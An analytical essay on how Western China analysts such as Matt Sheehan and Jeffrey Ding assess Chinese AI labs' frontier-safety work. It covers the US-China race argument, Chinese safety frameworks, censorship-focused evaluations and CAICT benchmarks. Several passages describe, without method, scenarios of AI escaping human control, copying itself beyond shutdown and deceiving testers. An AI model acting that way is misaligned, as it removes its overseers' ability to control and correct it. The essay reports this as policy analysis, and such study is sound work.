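# How Western China analysts judge Chinese AI labs' attention to frontier safety

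## The four writers and the claim they dispute

The race objection is the argument that the United States cannot restrain its AI companies because China will not restrain its own. Americans raise it against proposals to slow the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and against much milder proposals to test such models before release. Matt Sheehan, Jeffrey Ding, Jordan Schneider and Kevin Xu write about Chinese AI for Western readers, and each has criticized American accounts of it. They don't all make the same criticism, and only some of the four have written about whether Chinese labs take dangerous AI seriously.

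The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set out the objection in four steps, as he kept hearing it from people he spoke to about AI safety:

1. America has to slow AI development before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control.
2. America cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. So America cannot slow down.

The conclusion follows from the two lines about China, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. "America cannot slow down unless China does" is a judgement about strategy, while "China will not slow down" is a prediction about a foreign government and its companies, which requires some knowledge of China. Thompson had met many clever people in the AI industry who told him they were no experts on China and then used China to defend American strategy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington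 an AI race* traces the fear behind this argument to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

The argument carries weight in Washington. In May 2026, a few hours before the ceremony, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of powerful new AI models. "We're leading China," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want anything to get in the way of that lead. He signed a trimmed version two weeks later, as Sheehan (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. Voluntary testing is much milder than a slowdown, yet the same objection nearly stopped it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a softer version of the argument in a September 2026 essay that called for slowing down. He wrote that how much America can slow down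 is limited by its companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party.

Some critics set aside the question of China and dispute the strategic step. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety testing, including the delay and complexity it adds, costs about 1% as much as training a model. This is a decent answer to people who oppose testing rules, but a much weaker one to the four steps above, because a real slowdown means losing time, possibly a lot of it.

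Sheehan accepts part of the argument. He told Thompson that the two countries do face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both might be better off holding back but each fears what happens if it holds back alone. He doubts that whoever first builds a superhuman AI gains a decisive and permanent advantage. He has also tested the prediction that China won't slow down. He and Sophie Zhuang (2026) reported in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that they found scepticism in China's technical and policy circles rather than the flat rejection Americans had assumed.

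### Who the four are

Matt Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, where he co-directs a programme on Chinese AI. He lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and reads and speaks Mandarin. In *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast, he said his main method is to reverse engineer Chinese AI regulations by tracing their ideas back to the scholar or company that first proposed them. His example was China's rule on deepfakes. The technology company Tencent disliked the word "deepfake" and published reports promoting the friendlier term "deep synthesis", which was later used in the regulation's title.

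In early 2024 and again in early 2026, he also asked about twelve Chinese policy specialists to rank the AI risks that worried them most. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, he calls these surveys "very unscientific" and admits selection bias. Job losses rose from sixth place out of seven in 2024 to a near-tie for first with misinformation in 2026, far ahead of the other risks, including catastrophic risk.

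His likely bias comes from hearing from the Chinese specialists who are willing to talk to an American researcher. He also wants the two governments to talk, which gives him some stake in finding such talks worthwhile. But in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he wrote that when Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans can't just take their word for it.

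Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University and writes ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translations from Chinese writing on AI. In the interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), he drew on a review of about twenty large language models from Chinese labs. About half came with a section on ethics, governance or safety, which dealt mostly with bias, fairness and toxic content. Ding chooses which texts to translate, and he says openly that he wants to correct American misconceptions. His academic work also argues that countries gain more from spreading a technology through the economy than from inventing it, which inclines him to discount Chinese breakthroughs. In 2023 he was most bothered that Americans overrated Chinese AI, which he put one and a half to two years behind. That estimate is now out of date. In June 2026 Sheehan wrote that China had largely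 caught up, though American companies had since regained some of their advantage.

Jordan Schneider founded and edits ChinaTalk, a reader-supported newsletter and podcast. He is mainly an interviewer, and his influence comes from his choice of guests and questions. Interviewers often put a position to a guest to get a reaction, so his questions are poor evidence of his beliefs. His opinions are easier to find when he is answering questions, as he does for Thompson and in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*.

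Kevin Xu runs an investment firm, Interconnected Capital, and writes the newsletter Interconnected. He worked in the Obama White House and later at GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. (Selina Xu, the technology analyst who appeared with Sheehan on the podcast about different AI futures, is a different person.) In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, Schneider interviews Xu at length about the Chinese lab of that name. Xu warns that DeepSeek is an odd company and that people should pause before reading a pattern for China into it, which is good advice for this whole subject. His likely bias comes from his technology investing, his public investor's diary on one cloud-computing company, and his background in open source, which he plainly likes.

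Xu has written very little about AI safety, so he is the wrong person to cite for the view that Chinese labs care about dangerous AI. The closest thing is Interconnected's June 2023 post *China's Underestimated AI Convening Power*, about a Beijing conference that drew the head of OpenAI and four winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xu argued from the guest list that China can bring together the people who matter, and that no global framework for regulating AI would work without it. The post doesn't establish what Chinese labs do with their models. None of the open-source posts Xu published between May 2023 and August 2025 has a title about safety; the nearest is a list of likes and dislikes about President Biden's executive order on AI. Nor do any of the titles of the investor letters, stock diaries and pieces on open models he published from late July to mid-November 2025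 concern safety.

All four writers publish so much of other people's work that it is easy to attribute a view to the wrong person. Ding's newsletter once carried a translation of an essay by Zhou Zhihua, who leads one of China's top AI teams at Nanjing University. Zhou argued that researchers should not even touch "strong AI", a near equivalent of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at every kind of task. Ding cited the essay as proof that such discussions happen in China, but he judged them less robust and deep than the Western ones.

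Schneider runs ChinaTalk, but its staff write some of its articles. In September 2026 one of them, Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who felt he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". The post is not good evidence of worry about catastrophe, because Liu was mourning the coming loss of his own craft to AI and fearing a future in which a few companies keep the best models to themselves. Zhang and her colleagues Aqib Zakaria and Lily Ottinger also wrote the three scenarios for Chinese AI governance in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, one of which is called "Let It Rip".

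It is sometimes unclear which writer holds a view. Xu and Sheehan were both guests on ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* in July 2026. The show notes quote a remark that a Chinese lab would be "very bold and self-destructive" to release a frontier model without warning the authorities first, but they don't name the speaker. The four writers also know one another and appear on one another's programmes, so their agreement should not be counted as four independent findings.

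### Three claims that get mixed up

Frontier risks are the large-scale dangers that the most capable models could pose, chiefly loss of human control over the system and help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. People cite the four writers for three different claims related to these risks: that Chinese scientists and officials worry about them; that Chinese labs act on such worries, for instance by testing their models for dangerous abilities; and that American debate misdescribes China.

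Any of these can be true without the others. A prominent professor can warn of disaster while a nearby company releases its next model untested. Sheehan found roughly this in a 2024 survey of the field, with concern rising among scientists and officials but relatively little safety research coming from the leading companies. A lab might also test its models only because foreign customers ask for it. And Americans could be badly wrong about things in China that have no bearing on safety, such as how far Xi Jinping personally directs AI policy.

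Together, the three claims can weaken the picture of China as a reckless rival, which makes the prediction that it won't slow down feel so certain. They would not refute that prediction, because a lab can test whether each model helps users with pathogens and still build the next one as fast as its chips allow.

Sheehan has addressed all three claims, with the most detail on worry among scientists and officials and the least on the conduct of labs. Ding has also addressed all three. He is more skeptical than Sheehan about how deep the worry goes, and his evidence on labs includes his later checks on safety benchmarks. Schneider, speaking for himself, has mostly addressed the American side. For example, he told Thompson that the people building AI in the West have been shaped by the science fiction they read when young. Xu has addressed only the claim that Americans misdescribe China, and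 his argument is about open versus closed models.

### One word, two kinds of test

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In writing about AI, it can refer to frontier risks, to the cybersecurity of a system, or to whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political topics. Sheehan (2024) writes "safety/security" in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* wherever the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

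The phrase *anquan pinggu* (安全评估) means a "safety/security evaluation". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, has required these evaluations since its first AI rules, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might, for example, announce that its new chatbot passed one before launch.

An American reader who knows how OpenAI or Anthropic work will probably picture frontier testing, in which testers try to get a model to help design a new pathogen or break into a computer network, or watch whether it tries to escape its operator's control. They want to find out what the model can do when someone skilled pushes it.

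The CAC's evaluation of a public chatbot is different. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a company must submit a report of more than a hundred pages on training data and security measures, and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 risk categories. The model must also pass a test, which one press account puts at 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Some of these check whether the model refuses ordinary requests. It mustn't call Taiwan an independent country or explain what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Sheehan says a model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of the sensitive questions to pass. Vendors on the shopping site Taobao will prepare the paperwork for the equivalent of $2,000 to $11,000, and one promised ChinaTalk a finished set in fifteen working days.

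The two kinds of check can give opposite results for the same model. A small model too weak to endanger anyone could fail the CAC's evaluation over a clumsy answer about Tiananmen, while a model that writes working attack code could pass if no one asked it for any. Refusing a forbidden question counts as a success in a content check, but a refusal in a frontier test is weak evidence of safety, especially for an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model's trained parameters, so a determined user can train the refusals away.

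A reader who takes *anquan pinggu* to mean frontier testing will mistake routine compliance with censorship rules for evidence that labs act on frontier risks. The opposite mistake is to read *anquan* as censorship wherever it appears. Sheehan ruled out that reading of the Party leaders' July 2024 call for oversight of AI *anquan*, because they placed the call next to food safety and biosecurity and dealt with online content elsewhere.

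Frontier testing in the stricter sense does exist in China. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes a public monitor run by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that tracks and promotes AI safety work. The monitor scores 47 frontier models on cyber, biological, chemical, manipulation and loss-of-control risk. Concordia is an outside body, however, and accounts conflict on what the companies do themselves. The LessWrong post *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* says that Chinese AI companies neither test for dangerous capabilities before release nor follow published safety policies. ChinaTalk names at least one exception, the Beijing company Zhipu, which has said it uses a service from the internet firm NetEase for such tests. ChinaTalk also found that rules from the regulator, the CAC, rarely emphasise chemical, biological or nuclear misuse or misaligned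 models, and that weak scores by top Chinese companies drew little reaction.

This may change. One question on the July 2026 episode with Xu and Sheehan was whether the CAC's content-testing system could also cover cyber risk. If it does, a single *anquan pinggu* will test for both banned speech and hacking ability, and a reader will need the evaluation's date and list of questions to know what a company passed.

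## What policy documents and conversations show

Most of the evidence that Chinese scientists and officials worry about frontier risks comes from what they have published. In August 2024, Sheehan built an argument from the main texts. Eminent scientists who advise the government began to warn of catastrophe around 2020. Official language then became closer to theirs, and in July 2024 the Party leadership called for oversight of AI safety. The weakest step in this argument is the inference that the scientists' advice changed official language, because Chinese leaders had their own reasons to talk about controlling AI.

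### From Gao's paper to the Third Plenum

Wen Gao directs a major AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper about a system that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human ability. He and his co-authors wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had argued over this claim for years. Sheehan thought the paper notable because Gao sits on several high-level advisory bodies and is the only scientist who has led the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, in a study session on AI.

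Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He won the Turing Award during his thirty years at American universities, and graduates of the class he set up at Tsinghua have founded leading AI start-ups. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They named human extinction as a possible outcome and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author, Lan Xue, chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. In 2021 that committee wrote a set of ethical norms, one of which was that AI should always stay under human control. Xi Jinping used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

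This is the best-supported step, because a reader can trace a phrase from a committee of scholars to the head of the Party. But the phrase is short and easy for a Party leader to like. Sheehan notes that senior officials had long said AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", by which they seem to have meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. He was also cautious about China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier risks from Britain's 2023 summit. Chinese officials feared that other countries would shut them out of international rule-making, so they had a reason to sign whether or not they were worried about frontier risks.

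Companies play a small part in this history. Zhipu's chief executive signed a joint statement on red lines for AI development in Beijing in March 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge to put safeguards on large models. But university groups wrote much of the technical safety research, and Sheehan found that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little, unlike the American ones. The scientists also disagreed about how urgent the problem was. At Shanghai's World AI Conference that July, Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Gao, who had written of inevitable catastrophe, described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility.

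A few weeks later, the Party's leaders held the Third Plenum, a meeting that takes place about once every five years, to set economic and social policy. The official English version of their decision calls on China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like law. The clause is in the part on national security, in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, and follows items on food and drug safety and on biological threats. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics, rather than censorship.

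The AI clause's placement is a good argument that it isn't about censorship, but a weaker argument that it is about frontier risks. The item just before it concerns cybersecurity, so the leaders might also have meant protecting AI systems from hackers. The Party's follow-up texts did not settle the matter. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but not frontier risks, while an article in the *People's Daily* asked for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan wrote that it remained unclear which risks the Party had in mind and what it would do about them. He told the China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language, that the form of the oversight system was still up for debate.

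He also said that a new institution resembling the British and American AI safety institutes, whose core job is testing frontier models, would be a stronger signal than any document. China created a partial equivalent in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, and has mainly represented China in international discussions, so it is much weaker evidence than a new testing agency with its own staff and powers would have been.

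### The governance framework, 2024 to 2026

The plenum clause was one line long. For more detail, Sheehan turned to the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, has published it every September since 2024 under the guidance of the CAC. The framework pairs a list of risks with technical countermeasures. It isn't law, but officials use it to plan standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares the 2024 and 2025 versions.

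Some of the largest changes concerned work. In 2024 the drafters made a vague remark about AI changing traditional views of employment, fertility and education. A year later they wrote that labour was losing value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour was falling significantly. This fits the jump in worry about jobs in Sheehan's informal surveys. In his piece on AI and jobs, he reports that the fear extends from ordinary people to, as best he can tell, high-level officials, who have also begun to worry about the public's anxiety.

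The 2025 drafters also gave what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. They warned that flaws in a widely used model can spread to everything developers build on it, and that criminals can retrain the model for crime. The only remedy they proposed was a more thorough assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The drafters also worried that extremists and terrorists could use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and they advised developers to leave sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. To guard against loss of control, they wanted humans to keep the final decision and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

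The most alarming passage, an explicit loss-of-control scenario, was already in the first version in 2024, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In that version, which Sheehan has described as very light on AI safety, the drafters wrote that they couldn't rule out a future AI that would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and a general principle of "preventing loss of control". The growth in countermeasures is better evidence of rising concern than the scenario is, because somebody had to think about what to do.

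The acknowledgements for the 2025 version list government-adjacent technical bodies, universities, research labs, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, so the document is a good guide to what China's AI policy experts have in mind. It is less useful for judging what the leadership cares about most, because it covers nearly thirty risks and Sheehan and Singer had to leave open how the Party ranks them.

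TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will outrun human foresight and control. Gao had described the same mechanism five years earlier as a hypothetical. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a column that urges both countries to slow the race, cites the preface's warning. But a page after that warning, the framework's governance principles give development and safety equal weight and then name the promotion of AI innovation and development as the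 "first priority" (第一要务). The preface on its own is therefore an incomplete guide to whether China might slow down.

### On the table but undecided

Sheehan also asks people about Chinese policy, because a document can't show how firmly its drafters hold the views in it. In May 2026, as Trump and Xi began a summit, he discussed how the Chinese government views AI safety in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* with Schneider and Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council. Sheehan said the government had raised AI safety as a topic to think through but hadn't made up its mind about it.

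His evidence for this predated Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington that spring. Around September 2025, people involved in the framework had told him that the subject was on the agenda but that they didn't yet know what they thought. His contacts disagreed about how officials had reacted to Mythos. Some said officials saw one more cyber problem of a kind they had handled for years, while others said officials seemed "pretty shook" and wanted to talk. He suspected that it was the American side pushing AI safety as a summit topic.

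The development he was watching most closely was a new working group on technical standards for AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. The group is evidence of influence, because Zhou was one of the scientists who had called for a shift towards safety in 2024 and now had a hand in writing standards, and the standards committee has turned framework language into rules before. It doesn't show how fully Zhou has worked out his position. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reviews years of public comments by him and two other senior figures, and judges them broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy in the details.

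Sheehan then offered what he called a "half-baked take". Americans trying to make AI risk vivid soon mention terrorists with bioweapons, but Chinese specialists have been more sceptical of this danger. He suggested that Americans see their country as a target for terrorists from all over the world, while Chinese officials think of terrorists as domestic and from a specific ethnic group. Schneider and Gewirtz both told him it was a bad take. Schneider brought up Xinjiang, where by some accounts fear of extremist influence from abroad prompted the change in policy. Gewirtz said he could think of no regime more given to worst-case planning than the Party under Xi. In his view, Chinese officials worry less about AI and bioweapons because they assume AI adds little to what attackers can already do, and that assumption may be changing. Sheehan answered that the paranoia is real but usually concerns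 the United States rather than terrorist groups.

One convincing demonstration that a model helps amateurs make a pathogen could quickly change minds in Beijing if Gewirtz is right, but it might not if Sheehan is. Gewirtz proposed Japan as a rough test, because it has lived through a sarin attack. If the Japanese are unusually anxious about AI and chemical weapons, that would suggest experience of terrorism helps explain such concern. Nobody in the conversation knew whether they are. Schneider added that people in China can barely discuss terrorism in public, which makes their silence on the subject hard to interpret. Sheehan's own article with Singer also counts somewhat against him, because the 2025 drafters had named terrorists explicitly, so his idea works better as an explanation of why the risk ranks low than as a claim that officials ignore it.

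In September, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they still had plenty to talk about. That month, after Amodei's essay on slowing down, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering" and the state-run *Global Times* of a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang noticed that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei talked about China and only lightly addressed slowing down. In private conversations, some influential people in Chinese AI policy expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response, but Sheehan and Zhuang say the wider community is in no way embracing the idea.

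*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In May, Schneider had remarked that talk of existential risk had spread much less in China than in Berkeley, and the *Qiushi* warning was a notable exception. But the piece did not call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's own view.

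### Documents are cheap

The pseudonymous Lao Mein made an early and blunt version of the main objection in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2023. Some Western readers had taken hope from a set of Chinese AI guidelines. Lao Mein dismissed the text as a public-relations statement that nobody in China was discussing, and said that Chinese scientists know which phrases Western colleagues like to hear. On this view, an author gives up nothing by warning about catastrophe, so outsiders can learn very little from the warning.

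Sheehan and Singer offer a partial answer, with evidence that suggests the framework wasn't meant to impress foreigners. TC260 released it at a thoroughly domestic event the week before the UN General Assembly in September 2025, which would have been the obvious place to launch it for a foreign audience. Chinese diplomats used that meeting to promote a different initiative. TC260 had also drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of the 2024 version, and some of those standards have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer also report evidence on the other side: each version came with an official English translation, and the 2025 drafters tied the original to Xi's diplomatic initiative. The finished standards they mention cover the labelling of AI-generated content, an old concern of the censors. The framework does lead to rules, but its record so far doesn't show that the passages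 on loss of control will.

In 2025 critics turned from asking whether Chinese concern about AI safety was sincere to asking what "safety" meant in China. The China Media Project (2025) disputed the belief, which it associated with Sheehan among others, that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. Lee (2026) has since made the fullest version of this objection in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. She says Americans debate safety versus speed, while the dominant Chinese debate is about control versus speed. In her account, the Party wants AI to spread fast, and its immediate concern is that this might weaken its command of information, data and social order.

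Her clearest evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who set out six categories of AI risk. He began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) also highlighted the threat to the political regime. Reuters drew attention to Chen's warning in the same essay that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

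Lee infers Chen's priorities partly from the order of his list, much as Sheehan inferred the plenum's meaning from the position of a clause. The inference is weaker for Chen because Xi's national security doctrine treats political security as the foundation of all other kinds. A security minister would probably list it first whatever he thought about rogue AI. Chen's remedies are better evidence, because none that Lee lists involves slowing development or testing models for dangerous abilities.

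Lee's argument about institutions is stronger. She puts Chen's ministry and the CAC on the side of control, and the planning commission and the industry ministry on the side of speed. The latter two are carrying out a plan to raise the adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The people who worry about frontier risks, such as those at Shanghai AI Lab, some academics and parts of the science ministry, appear to have far less authority than either side. She admits that the camps overlap. One important overlap is that the CAC supervises the committee that writes the safety framework, so the official warnings about loss of control have come through one of the strongest bureaucracies in the system, even if the experts behind them have little power of their own. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI. Sheehan and Singer had already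 partly answered her question when they wrote that an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control.

The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report, suggests why an official might blend the two kinds of control. Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. An official who trusts those powers can believe that loss of control is possible without worrying much about it. A shutdown might not work, however, on a system that had already copied itself elsewhere, as in the 2024 drafters' scenario.

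Sheehan accepts much of Lee's case. In 2024 he quoted the Party saying that "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and wrote that leaders feared falling further behind the United States at least as much as they feared unsafe AI. In a policy history, Singer and Sheehan (2025) treat control and growth as competing imperatives. In October 2025 they wrote that control of political content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and would probably remain so, and that China weighs development above risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They described China's earlier talk of safety as mostly symbolic. Sheehan also told Thompson that China's leaders don't share the American habit of judging each new piece of evidence by whether it brings artificial general intelligence closer.

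Analysts disagree about whether the present order of priorities will last. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the Party handles a new technology in a sequence of "control, harness, govern". It first secures political control of speech, which for AI took from 2021 to 2023, then spreads the technology through the economy, and finally deals with the wider harms. He placed China at the start of the last stage, citing an April 2026 regulation on human-like AI that addresses addiction and effects on minors. Gewirtz expected a broader crackdown on AI companies like the one that hit the internet giants after years of relative freedom. In Lee's view, political control allows development to continue, and nothing in her account implies that the Party will address frontier risks later. The internet precedent supports Sheehan on the sequence, but the later internet rules dealt with privacy, monopoly and finance,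 where harms had already happened. A binding rule that made labs test for frontier risks before release would be good evidence for his view. The closest so far are joint guidelines from May 2026, which require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. Reuters reports that they name "operational loss of control" as a risk, a phrase that covers both an AI office assistant deleting the wrong files and the risks Gao had in mind.

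Documents and interviews can show that Chinese experts and officials know about loss of control, roughly where it ranks beside jobs, political content and growth, and which people have a say, but they can't show what a lab does in the weeks before it releases a model. According to a press report that Lee cites, DeepSeek tests its models internally for frontier risks and doesn't publish the results. An outsider couldn't learn from any of the framework's three versions which dangers DeepSeek tests for, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.

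## What tests and published results show

Sheehan also gave his bluntest judgement of the labs in the May 2026 ChinaTalk conversation with Schneider and Gewirtz, saying that Chinese labs are "nowhere near" the American ones in how they test their models for frontier risks. Citing him only for the view that Chinese concern is underrated would give an incomplete account of his position. He gave no figures, and he made the comment while arguing that specialists in the two countries should share high-level information about testing methods, partly so that Chinese testing improves. He admitted that this is tricky, because learning to test a model for a dangerous ability can also help people build that ability.

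He called the situation a "funny inverse". Chinese labs have so many compulsory checks to pass that they don't add voluntary ones, while American labs have historically faced little regulation and put a lot of energy into voluntary testing.

### Does compliance crowd out testing?

Compliance is a real burden on Chinese labs. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and reports that AI companies deal with the CAC every week and sometimes every day. The cost of the paperwork can't matter much to a company that trains frontier models if vendors on Taobao will prepare a full set for $11,000 or less. But compliance might still crowd out frontier testing by taking up the attention of a few senior people.

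A rival explanation is a shortage of resources. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Chinese labs that manage with too few advanced chips but have to spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese-made ones. Labenz also got the impression that established companies such as Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent were more inclined to do safety work than start-ups racing to catch up. The CAC regulates both groups, so its rules don't easily explain the difference. Money might explain it, although Labenz couldn't identify the reason, and big companies also have more to lose by annoying the government. Small organisations can still do some frontier testing, since Concordia AI scores 47 models and is tiny beside any of these companies.

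Start-ups have a third possible reason, which Labenz compares to Meta's thinking when it released its Llama models. If an American model has been in public use for a year without a disaster, an equally capable Chinese model probably won't cause one either. This argument was fair when Chinese models were a year or more behind. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described the excitement over GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu that seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability well below that of the strongest closed American models and about level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February.

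But even that lag is only about four months, which leaves little time to learn from other people's accidents. The gap may have narrowed since then. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reported Anthropic's finding that the next version, GLM-5.3, combined strong hacking ability with weak safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its claim about the safeguards deserves some caution. The start-ups' reasoning also overlooks that an American company can monitor how people use its closed model and cut off their access. A year without incidents for that model is therefore little evidence about the safety of an open-weight model that nobody can monitor.

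The remaining possible explanation is a lack of concern. The evidence on this is thin and consists mostly of what people told visitors. Leaders of one big Chinese technology company insisted to Labenz that they care about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He also heard second-hand that some Chinese people regard AI safety as a Western plot to slow China down. His best guess is that companies and officials have come to accept that the government sets standards, and that a company would be overstepping if it published its own.

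This is close to Sheehan's explanation, but it is more convincing because it doesn't depend on compliance using up anyone's time, and the paperwork takes little. The law professor Zhang Linghan said in an interview that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. A lab that waits for the government to tell it what to test will therefore test mostly for forbidden content.

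### Ding's two checks

Outside bodies also test Chinese models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Western readers tend to hear about a benchmark only when it launches. In *Abandoned?*, issue 315 of his newsletter ChinAI (2025), Ding checked what had become of three Chinese safety benchmarks.

Two of the three benchmarks had hardly changed. The group behind SuperCLUE-Safety posted updates to its other benchmarks at least weekly, but it had posted nothing about SuperCLUE-Safety since launching it in September 2023 and had last added new models to it in January 2024. The project page for Flames, which Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University built to check models' values, dated from December 2023. The third benchmark belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank. CAICT released new results every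 quarter, but the benchmark's scope seemed to be shrinking. Its first tests, in April 2024, covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The results published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh and acknowledged that he might have missed something. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he still saw only hallucination tests. In ChinAI issue 351, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (March 2026), he wrote that he had been wrong about the shrinking scope because he had overlooked CAICT's detailed tests of models that write code.

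CAICT published the results of its coding tests in July 2025. It tested nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Of the 15, it rated one a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the main finding was that most models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. So a state-backed body was testing for at least one frontier risk and publishing results unfavorable to the companies.

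CAICT protected the companies by leaving the model's name out of most results. Eleven models were rated medium or high risk, and only six of the models tested came from Zhipu and DeepSeek, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have received one of those ratings. The totals don't show which two models were rated high risk. CAICT recruits companies with the help of an industry alliance, and it may need to offer anonymity to get them to take part, but anonymity also removes most of the pressure on a company to fix a bad result.

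The CAICT report that Ding translated also shows how much *anquan* can cover. CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning steps they examined in DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of "content security risk". CAICT also reported that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to elicit it. Researchers at Peking University found that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make R1 reason without stopping, which is a nuisance and a security flaw but not a catastrophic risk.

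In February 2026, CAICT widened its testing plans by releasing a second version of its benchmark, which adds self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia called it the most comprehensive overhaul yet in AI Safety in China. The results CAICT published during 2025 had covered only hallucination and coding models, which confirms part of Ding's original complaint.

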